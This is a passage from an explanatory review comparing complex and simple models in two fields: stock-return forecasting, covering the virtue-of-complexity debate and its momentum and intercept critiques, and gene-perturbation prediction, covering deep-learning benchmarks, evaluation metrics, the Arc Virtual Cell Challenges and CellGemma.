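Kelly, Malamud and Zhou went much further with the ratio of features to rows. They argued that return models should be as large as a researcher can compute, and called this the virtue of complexity. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2024. Their main test forecasts the American market with 14 of Goyal and Welch's predictors plus the previous month's market return:

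1. Draw 15 random weights from a normal distribution and form a weighted sum of the predictors.
2. Multiply the sum by 2 and take its sine and cosine, which gives two features.
3. Repeat with new random weights until there are up to 12,000 features.
4. Fit a ridge regression to the latest 12 months, forecast the next month, and invest in the market in proportion to the forecast.
5. Move forward a month and refit.

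This is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output coefficients. Kelly and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results. The table compares these averages with linear regressions on the 15 original predictors. The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio but counts only the return that exposure to the market does not explain.

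| Training window | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 12 months | Linear, strong ridge | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 features, strong ridge | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 120 months | Linear, no penalty | −26.6% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 120 months | Linear, strong ridge | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features, strong ridge | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

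The working paper's introduction gives 0.47 as the gain in Sharpe ratio over holding the market, but the results table lists it as the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. Guo and colleagues report 0.51 for holding the market from 1931 to 2020. The better argument for the strategy is its information ratio of 0.31, with a t-statistic of 2.9. Combining the strategy with the market in the best proportions would have given a Sharpe ratio of about √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.60, though nobody could have known those proportions in advance.

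Most of the improvement over the unpenalised linear regression came from the ridge penalty. With 15 inputs and 12 rows, that regression is close to the double-descent peak. With the same penalty, the linear model had a Sharpe ratio close to the complex model's. However, the complex strategy still had an information ratio of 0.26, with a t-statistic of 2.5, after Kelly and colleagues accounted for the penalised linear strategy.

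The penalty of 1,000 roughly halves the fit in a typical direction. This is because 12,000 standardised features fitted to 12 months vary in at most 12 directions, and their average variance per direction is about 1,000. Without an explicit penalty, the minimum-norm fit still shrinks the forecasts somewhat.

This implicit shrinkage is seldom enough to give accurate return forecasts. Under the least-squares formula, a model that has more features than rows and fits the training data exactly can beat a forecast of zero only if the signal is stronger than the noise, and in returns it is far weaker. Laguerre derives a related boundary for random features. The model needs a certain minimum penalty to beat zero, however strong the signal is, and it needs a stronger penalty if the signal is weaker or the relationship changes after training.

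Kelly and colleagues reply that accuracy is the wrong test, since a strategy can make money with a negative R². Suppose a model's forecasts are always three times the true expected return. If the true expected return would give an R² of 1 per cent, the model's R² is −3 per cent. The investor's positions are three times too large, but expected gains and risk both triple, so the Sharpe ratio is unchanged. This is a good reason to report both R² and the Sharpe ratio, although an investor who trusted the size of the forecasts would take far too much risk.

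### Nagel's momentum explanation

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy earned money in historical data but disputes that it learned anything from its 12 months of training. With more features than months, the unpenalised forecast is exactly a weighted sum of the 12 training returns. The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each earlier month resemble the current ones. With very many random features, the similarity between the current predictors $x_t$ and those $k$ months earlier is approximately

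$$\exp\left(-2\lVert x_t-x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

The double bars denote distance. At a distance of 0.2, the similarity is 0.92, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the latest month is usually the most similar to the present and its return gets the most weight. The result is a form of momentum strategy, which invests more after prices have risen. When the predictors are volatile, all the distances grow, the weights shrink and the strategy invests less. Kelly and colleagues also rescale each feature within the training window, which changes the formula, but the forecasts from Nagel's adjusted version have a correlation of 0.93 with theirs.

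Nagel then built the same kind of strategy by hand. It weights the last 12 returns, from 12/78 for the latest down to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the predictors. It uses no random features and fits no coefficients. Nagel compared this strategy with the complex model, without a ridge penalty, on the real data and on two artificial versions. The figures are information ratios.

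| Data | Complex model | Hand-built momentum | Complex model after accounting for momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.255 | 0.388 | 0.100 |
| Returns altered so that they tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 | −0.066 |
| Predictors scrambled, returns unchanged | 0.228 | 0.388 | 0.086 |

In the second row, Nagel added a random component to the returns that made gains tend to follow losses and losses follow gains. A model that learned from its training data should have stopped following momentum, but the complex model kept following it and lost money. The added component has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a month, which would make learning difficult for any model. This noise could explain why the model didn't learn the reversals, but not why it kept following momentum.

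In the third row, Nagel randomly flipped the sign of each monthly surprise in the predictors. This removed most of their information about future returns but preserved their persistence and changes in volatility. The complex strategy's information ratio barely fell. This result is the strongest evidence for Nagel's account, although Nagel acknowledges that the scrambled predictors could still carry information through their volatility. Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test with artificial predictors of constant volatility. Nagel finds the strategy's failure in that test unsurprising, because those predictors had no changes in volatility for it to follow.

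In the original paper, Kelly and colleagues found that ordinary 12-month momentum did not explain their strategy's returns. They also found that the most useful inputs were the ones that change fastest, led by the previous month's market return. Nagel added the link to predictor volatility, which accounts for about two-thirds of the strategy's extra return. The remaining third is not statistically significant.

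### The missing intercept

Guo and colleagues trace the result to an even simpler rule, which is to forecast the average of the training returns. The original regressions had no intercept and did not centre the features, so the coefficients had to capture the market's average return. Guo and colleagues added an intercept that the ridge penalty does not shrink, so the forecast approaches the training average as the penalty grows. They prove that if the features have no predictive value, the best penalty is infinite and the best forecast is that average.

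Their results with a 12-month training window show how little the features then add. The figures are Sharpe ratios.

| Test period | Holding the market | 12-month average | 12,000 features, penalty 1,000 | 12,000 features, validated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Over the full period, the returns of the strategy with a penalty of 1,000 had a 0.97 correlation with those of the 12-month-average strategy. The features' extra return was not significant in any period. Guo and colleagues also replaced each month's features with a block from a random date and refitted the model. About two-thirds of 100 such runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with correctly dated features.

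The "historical average" that Guo and colleagues use covers only the last 12 months, so it is itself a momentum forecast, unlike the long-run average a cautious forecaster might use. This largely reconciles their account with Nagel's. Both find that the complex model gives large weight to recent returns, and they disagree mainly about whether volatility timing adds anything. Nagel's strategy earned no significant extra return once Guo and colleagues accounted for the 12-month average.

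Their study has a weak procedure for choosing the penalty. Each choice rests on the error in a single validation month, and that error is mostly noise. The method chose the largest available penalty in 48 per cent of months, but this is weak evidence about the best penalty in any particular month. The results with fixed penalties are more persuasive, and Elmore and Strauss (2025) found the same pattern. They report a correlation of 97.5 per cent between the 12-month average return and forecasts from random features with a large penalty.

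Nagel also summarises other critiques. Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 separate strategies. Buncic found in 2025 that performance no longer rises with complexity if the forecasts are averaged across random draws before scoring. Fallahgoul derived limits on learning which imply that no method can learn a complex relationship from only 12 months of data.

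### The defence of complexity

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond that these challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of features) from its effective complexity after shrinkage. According to Nagel, they answer Buncic by pointing out that an average of many small random models is effectively a large model, so averaging first makes the supposedly simple competitors complex too. Guo and colleagues report that Kelly and Malamud think predictor volatility summarizes the strategy better in economic terms than momentum does.

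The theory survives much of the criticism. The original proof shows that, under its assumptions and with suitable shrinkage, adding features improves the expected performance of a model with the wrong form. Showing that one 12-month strategy follows momentum does not refute that result. Nagel agrees that large, well-regularised models may predict returns better than artificially small ones, and doubts only that researchers can detect the benefit in such short samples.

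*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) offers indirect support for complexity. It estimates a lower bound on the market's true predictability that is around 10 to 20 times the R² that models typically achieve out of sample. If that is right, returns contain a complex signal that existing models miss. But the estimate would also be consistent with Nagel's account if the signal needs centuries of data to learn.

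### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The most direct test of learning would be an experiment with a planted signal. Researchers could keep the real predictors and generate artificial returns from a known nonlinear function of them, with a true R² of 1 or 2 per cent. If the complex model can learn from 12 months of data, its positions should follow the planted function, even in months when momentum implies the opposite position. If Nagel is right, its positions should hardly change when researchers plant a different function.

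Another test is whether performance improves with more training data, as it should if the model learns a stable relationship. The market-timing strategy had its highest Sharpe ratio with the shortest training window. Nagel contrasts this with a related model of many individual stocks, which did better with 360 months of data than with 12, a result that is easier to explain by learning. A relationship that changes quickly could also favour short windows, and ruling this out requires artificial data in which the relationship stays fixed.

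New market data will take too long to settle the matter. A t-statistic is roughly the information ratio times the square root of the number of years. With an information ratio of 0.31, the t-statistic would therefore take about 40 years to reach 1.96, and with the 0.10 that remained after Nagel accounted for momentum, it would take almost 400. Other countries' markets could provide evidence sooner, although they often move together. The researchers would have to choose the features, penalty and competing momentum rules before looking at the returns.

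On present evidence, Nagel's and Guo's explanations fit the 12-month results better than learning does. The complex strategy behaves almost the same when its predictors have lost most of their information, and most of its gains came before the mid-1970s. These findings do not undermine Gu and colleagues' networks, which had decades of data on thousands of stocks. However, those networks beat the best linear methods by much less than they beat unpenalised least squares.

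### A benchmark across financial markets

*Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, reports a wider comparison of about a dozen methods on 25 datasets covering shares, bonds, currencies and other markets. The methods include classical statistical models, deep networks and two hybrids. The table compares their results on 12 datasets of returns and five of funding-stress spreads, which are price gaps that tend to widen when borrowing becomes difficult. R² is measured against the historical average.

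| Data | Method | Median MASE | Median R² | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Historical average | 0.746 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns | Classical | 0.832 | −0.038 | −0.079 |
| Returns | Hybrid | 0.812 | −0.025 | −0.347 |
| Returns | Deep learning | 0.726 | −0.029 | −0.258 |
| Funding spreads | Historical average | 1.784 | 0 | 0 |
| Funding spreads | Classical | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.428 |
| Funding spreads | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.621 | 0.552 |
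| Funding spreads | Deep learning | 0.492 | 0.624 | 0.541 |

Funding spreads have recurring patterns, such as pressure around the end of each quarter, and all three families predict them much better than the average does. The Office of Financial Research says newer methods double predictive accuracy for these spreads, but the gain over classical methods is smaller when measured by medians. Deep learning's median scaled error is 29 per cent lower than that of classical methods, and its median R² is 0.624, compared with 0.569.

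On returns, deep learning has the best median MASE but a negative median R². The two measures can rank forecasts differently because MASE uses absolute errors and R² uses squared ones. Suppose an asset returns 0 per cent in four months and 5 per cent in a fifth, and the historical average is 1 per cent. A model that always predicts zero has a mean absolute error of 1, compared with 1.6 for the average. But its squared errors add up to 25, compared with 20 for the average, so its R² is −0.25. The model is closer in most months but misses the large return by more. The medians are also taken across many combinations of method and dataset, so the middle MASE and the middle R² need not come from the same forecast.

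A MASE of 0.726 is also less impressive than it sounds. If MASE is scaled against a forecast that repeats the last value, that forecast does badly on returns because it carries one month's noise into the next. For independent, normally distributed returns, predicting the true average every month would give a MASE of about 1/√2, or 0.71, without any ability to tell good months from bad. The historical average scored 0.746 in the benchmark.

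Deep learning's mean R² of −0.258 is far below its median, so some of its return forecasts failed badly. All the methods in the benchmark predicted each series only from its own past, so they could not use company characteristics or the interactions between them, which gave Gu and colleagues' networks most of their advantage.

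## Worked case: predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Biologists can turn a single gene in a cell up or down and measure how thousands of other genes respond. They can use two versions of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, CRISPR interference to turn the gene down and CRISPR activation to turn it up. They then count each gene's RNA copies in each cell, which shows how active the gene is. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs of genes, and the same change can have different effects in different types of cell. Nobody can test every combination, so researchers train models to predict the results of untried experiments.

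These datasets offer far fewer training examples than their cell counts suggest. Researchers usually average all the cells that received the same perturbation (a change to a gene or pair of genes) and predict that average profile. A dataset of 100,000 cells with 200 perturbations therefore has only 200 training rows, each with thousands of outcomes.

### Seven deep models against simple addition

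In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep models with deliberately simple rules. Five (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were single-cell foundation models, which are networks pretrained on gene activity in millions of cells. The other two were GEARS, which uses a database of gene functions, and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict perturbation effects, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a ridge regression to turn these models' output into predictions of gene activity.

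The first test used data from K562 leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then used them to predict the other 62. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual activity across the 1,000 most active genes.

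One baseline predicts no change from untreated cells, known as controls. The other adds up the separate effects of the two genes. If $y^{\varnothing}$ is the average profile of the control cells, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the profiles after changing gene A or gene B alone, the additive prediction is

$$\hat y^{AB} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Suppose a third gene has an activity of 2.0 (on a logarithmic scale) in control cells, 3.0 after a change to A and 2.4 after a change to B. The additive rule predicts 3.4 after a change to both.

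All seven deep models had substantially higher errors than the additive rule, although the rule uses no data on pairs. Other error measures and other selections of genes gave the same overall result.

Addition is hard to beat here because the effect of perturbing two genes is usually close to the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for interactions, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum by more than chance would explain. They found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. A deep model could still be valuable for finding these exceptions, but none found them better than the no-change rule did. The models mostly predicted that perturbing two genes together would have less effect than the sum. They seldom predicted a greater effect, and were usually wrong when they did.

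Many of the predictions barely depended on which genes the biologists had changed. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same activity after every perturbation, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real values. For example, five of the seven models predicted almost no change in two haemoglobin genes, despite strong effects in the single-gene data. Checking the spread of predictions would reveal these near-constant outputs.

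Better tuning might have helped some of the models. The researchers mostly used default settings and allowed at most three days of fine-tuning, which gave scFoundation only five passes through the data. But they asked the models' developers to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published figures come from the original code.

### Genes absent from the training data

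The additive rule needs a measurement of each gene on its own. For genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three datasets of single genes turned down by CRISPR interference, two from K562 cells and one from another cell line, RPE1. The simplest baseline predicts the average training profile for every new gene. The other is a linear model:

$$\hat Y = G\,W P^{\top} + b$$

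Each column of $\hat Y$ is the predicted profile for one perturbation, and $b$ is the average training profile. $G$ has a row of 10 numbers for each measured gene, which summarise how its activity varies across the training perturbations. $P$ has a row for each perturbed gene, copied from $G$. Ridge regression fits the 100 numbers in $W$. If an untested gene's activity tends to rise and fall with that of the genes needed to build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, the model can predict that turning it down will have much the same effect as turning down one of those genes. If every number in $W$ is zero, the model predicts the average profile.

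None of the deep models consistently beat either the average or the linear model. This test left out CPA because it cannot predict unseen perturbations, and scFoundation because the datasets lacked most of the genes it requires.

The researchers also tested whether the deep models had learned useful information that their final layers did not use. They put the numerical descriptions of genes from scGPT and scFoundation, and those of perturbations from GEARS, into the linear model. With these descriptions, the linear model predicted as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS. With the descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation, it also beat the average, but it did not consistently beat the linear model that had learned everything from the training data.

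The best method on all three datasets was a linear model whose $P$ came from another perturbation experiment. To predict responses in RPE1 cells, for example, it used a 10-number summary of how K562 cells had responded to the same perturbations. The perturbed genes were new to the training data, but biologists had already measured their effects in the other experiment. For one dataset, that experiment used the same cell line, which makes the task easier. Data on perturbed cells clearly improved the predictions, whereas pretraining on ordinary cells had helped only slightly.

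The original articles on these models had also included baselines, but some were weak. The linear model in scGPT's comparison appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. As in the 36 tasks for which a language model wrote conventional baselines, a published win is weak evidence for a model until someone has tried a stronger simple method. The benchmark covers only four datasets, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues chose because the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them.

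Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found much the same in three datasets. They scored predictions by Pearson delta, the correlation across genes between the predicted and actual changes from control cells. The average profile of perturbed cells scored 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT. On just the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT was ahead in two of the three datasets, but the overall difference was not significant.

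They also found perturbed cells mislabelled as controls in a popular version of one dataset. This version is distributed with GEARS, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used it too. Such errors distort any score that measures change from the controls, but they don't distort a plain squared error.

### How a repeat experiment can lose to the average

The average profile can score well, but it is the same for every perturbed gene, so a biologist can't use it to choose which gene to turn down for a desired effect. When Wong and colleagues ranked predictions by how closely they resembled the true profile of each perturbation, the average did no better than chance.

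*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the average does so well on the usual scores. The first is that squared error weights all genes equally, although most perturbations change only a few of them. In an invented example, turning down a gene moves 20 of 1,000 measured genes by 1 unit from the average perturbed profile and leaves the other 980 at the average. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 for every gene. The average profile then has an expected total squared error of 60, with 20 from the missed changes and 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 from the noise.

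Suppose a second laboratory repeats the experiment, and a researcher uses the new measurements to predict the original ones. Both sets contain noise, so the expected error is 40 + 40 = 80. The repeat experiment is therefore a worse predictor than the average, even though the 20 real changes are five times the size of the noise and most would be easy to see.

Mejia and colleagues propose a weighted squared error:

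$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the genes that most clearly distinguish a perturbation from all the others. The table assumes that the 20 changed genes share 90 per cent of the weight.

| Prediction | Total squared error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Average perturbed profile | 60 | 0.94 |
| Repeat experiment | 80 | 0.08 |
| One-third repeat experiment, two-thirds average | 53 | 0.44 |
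| The 20 changes exactly right, plus 500 false changes of 1 unit | 540 | 0.09 |

The repeat experiment scores far better than the average on the weighted error, which matches how a biologist would rank them. Mejia and colleagues use a similar comparison to estimate the best achievable score. They use half of the cells with a given perturbation to predict the other half, which gives a noise ceiling like the one from repeated measurements.

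The choice of error measure also affects training. A model trained to minimise squared error on sparse, noisy changes can do well by predicting the average every time, which may be why so many predictions barely varied. When Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS with the weighted error, its predictions varied more and it performed better.

### The case for the deep models

The October 2025 preprint *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* applies this reasoning to 14 datasets and 13 error measures. It tests each measure on positive controls, which contain real information about a perturbation, and negative controls, which do not. If a measure scores the two almost the same, a deep model's failure to beat the average on that measure is not evidence that the model has learned nothing. Squared error and Pearson delta often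 failed this test, while weighted and rank-based measures passed it consistently. On the measures that passed, deep models beat the average, the no-change rule and linear baselines. For pairs of genes, they sometimes beat the additive rule.

This seriously challenges the claim that deep models predict no better than the average. If even a repeat of the experiment can have a larger squared error than the average, the earlier benchmarks could have failed to detect something real that the models had learned.

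But poor calibration doesn't fully excuse their results. The third row of the table shows that a prediction with real information can also beat the average on squared error, if the researcher shrinks it far enough towards the average. The improvement in the example is small, from 60 to 53 where perfect knowledge would give 40, so a benchmark might not detect it. Even so, a model that does clearly worse than the average has predicted changes that are too large for their accuracy.

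Weighted errors can also mislead, because they give little weight to genes that didn't really change and so barely penalize false changes in them. The prediction in the last row has a weighted error almost as low as the repeat experiment's, even though it wrongly lists 500 genes as changed, which could send a biologist after hundreds of false leads.

The new measures weaken the result for pairs of genes less than the other results. The additive rule makes a different prediction for every pair, so its success can't come from predicting the average, and in the rebuttal neural networks beat it in only some comparisons.

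### Responses that most perturbations share

The second reason for the average's success is that very different perturbations often change cells in similar ways relative to control cells, for example by causing a stress response. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, studied these shared differences in ten datasets. In the RPE1 data, 46 per cent of perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25 per cent of control cells. Some experiments also tested only genes with related functions, which can create a shared response.

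A model that has learned only this shared response can still have a high Pearson delta. If the shared part makes up half the squared size of each response, and the rest is unrelated to it, predicting the shared part alone gives a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71.

To measure the shared part, Viñas Torné and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each perturbation's change from the controls and the average change. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity ranged from 0.76 in one widely used dataset to 0.32 or less in others. Models scored best where the similarity was highest. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between average similarity and Pearson delta was 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

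Systema, their evaluation method, measures changes from the average perturbed profile instead of from the controls, which removes most of the shared response. All the scores dropped sharply under this method. On unseen single genes, scGPT was slightly ahead of the other methods, but its correlations were still low. On gene pairs where the training data included neither gene, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative correlations.

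The deep models had therefore learned a little about individual genes. In the largest K562 dataset, scGPT was most accurate for genes involved in basic processes such as building proteins. It could also partly distinguish genes whose loss damages chromosomes from those whose loss does not, with an AUC of 0.73. These results are compatible with predictions that hardly vary, because a correlation depends on the pattern of the predicted changes, not their size.

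Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that squared error may be more reliable when responses are similar, because it doesn't depend on the controls, but the rebuttal lists it among the poorly calibrated measures. Both can be right, since squared error avoids the problem with the controls but still gives too little weight to the few genes that change. A benchmark that reports only one of these scores can easily favour the wrong model.

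### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to settle such questions with an annual contest on unpublished data. For the first Virtual Cell Challenge, its biologists reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Entrants received some of the results for training and had to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

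The organisers ranked teams on three scores. The first measured how well a prediction matched its own perturbation compared with the others, and the second measured how well it identified the genes that changed. The third was the mean absolute error over all genes. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025), almost every model did worse than the baseline on absolute error. The leaderboard did not penalise teams for doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

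Teams then found that they could improve the first score by multiplying their predicted changes by a large number. It ranked the true profiles by their summed absolute distance from the prediction. Let $p_i$ be the predicted change in gene $i$, $t_i$ the change in one of the true profiles, and $k$ the multiplier. Once $k$ is large enough, and provided $p_i$ is not zero,

$$|k p_i - t_i| = k|p_i| - \operatorname{sign}(p_i)\,t_i$$

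The first term is the same for every true profile, so the ranking no longer depends on the predicted sizes, only on whether the predicted directions match the large true changes. Multiplying the predictions also makes the absolute error much worse, but a team already below the baseline received no further penalty for this.

The blogger gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reported that such transformations could sometimes make random data score better than the top models. Arc Institute acknowledges that larger predictions raised the first score, but says teams still needed real biological signal to identify the changed genes and reach the top places.

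The organisers concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics". The winners, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. They had found that networks alone did not reliably beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores. The third-placed team used statistics to combine measured responses from other cell lines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how an ordinary regression model led the contest at one stage, although it did not finish among the winners.

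Deep learning did better in a separate prize that the organisers added during the contest. They ranked the 50 top-scoring final entries on seven measures. A generative network from Altos Labs, pretrained on about 7 million cells, had the best average rank. That ranking compares the entries with one another, so it doesn't show that the network beat the baselines on every measure.

### The 2026 Challenge and other cell lines

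The second contest, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), was harder. Entrants had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. They received data on untreated cells from each line but no perturbation results, and they could train on any other data they had. The organisers combined six scores because the narrower scoring of 2025 had encouraged teams to optimise for the scores instead of the biology.

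Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that its laboratory had won Arc's virtual cell competition. DeepTech, a Chinese technology publication, gives the fullest account of the results in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

| Place | Team | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Statistical weighting of earlier experiments, with its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines |
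| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | Separate models for the direction and size of changes, from 222 public datasets |
| 3 | X-team, from the company Xaira | 0.3263 | Foundation model combined with measured responses and a statistical correction |

All three, like the teams in fourth and fifth place, started from measured responses in other cell lines and adjusted them to the new one. They could do this because nearly all the genes had already been tested in other lines. Of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 were in public data on K562 cells and 298 were in data on two other lines. The best linear model in the benchmark by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also used measured responses from other cell lines.

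Large amounts of private data probably helped Illumina, whose lead over second place was more than five times the gap between second and seventh. But FlowState came second with public data and no pretrained foundation model, so neither private data nor such a model was essential for a high place. A ranking of whole entries can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Researchers would have to train the different models on the same experiments to do that.

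According to the organisers' analysis, as DeepTech reports it, the models still relied heavily on what cell lines have in common. When the top ten models on the leaderboard predicted the effect of perturbing the same gene in different lines, their predictions had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the real responses. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

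The models also predicted too many changes. On the leaderboard data, a typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 and X-team's between 122 and 136. A model's high score therefore does not mean a biologist could trust its list of affected genes. Results were worst on a brain-tumour cell line, where a typical perturbation changed about 100 genes.

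### A foundation model that beats the average

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reported a clearer success for deep learning. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, Google Research and two American universities, trained a language model on data from more than 564 million cells and then on 10 datasets of perturbations, including drugs, immune-system signals and changes to genes.

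CellGemma predicts only how a response will differ from the average response, much like a network trained on a regression's residuals. This should make it harder to get a good training score from the shared response alone.

Wang and colleagues compared CellGemma with eight other methods in 32 test settings, such as unseen genes, drugs or cell lines. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual changes as a percentage of the highest achievable value. CellGemma reached 49 per cent, the average response 33 per cent, and the best published model covering a similarly broad range of settings 31 per cent. CellGemma thus closed about a quarter of the gap between the average response and the highest achievable value. The older model's result also shows that it was still common at the end of 2026 for models to predict less accurately than the average response.

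A measurement of the same perturbation in another cell line, where one exists, is a stronger baseline than the average response. The leading teams in the 2026 Challenge used such measurements. For a new drug or an untested gene, there may be no such measurement, and a model that beats the average could be the best guide available.

Wang and colleagues also tested CellGemma's predictions in the laboratory. They used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. None of the compounds they tested had appeared in the training data. Some increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. Testing an equal number of compounds chosen by a simple baseline would show how much of this success came from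 the model.
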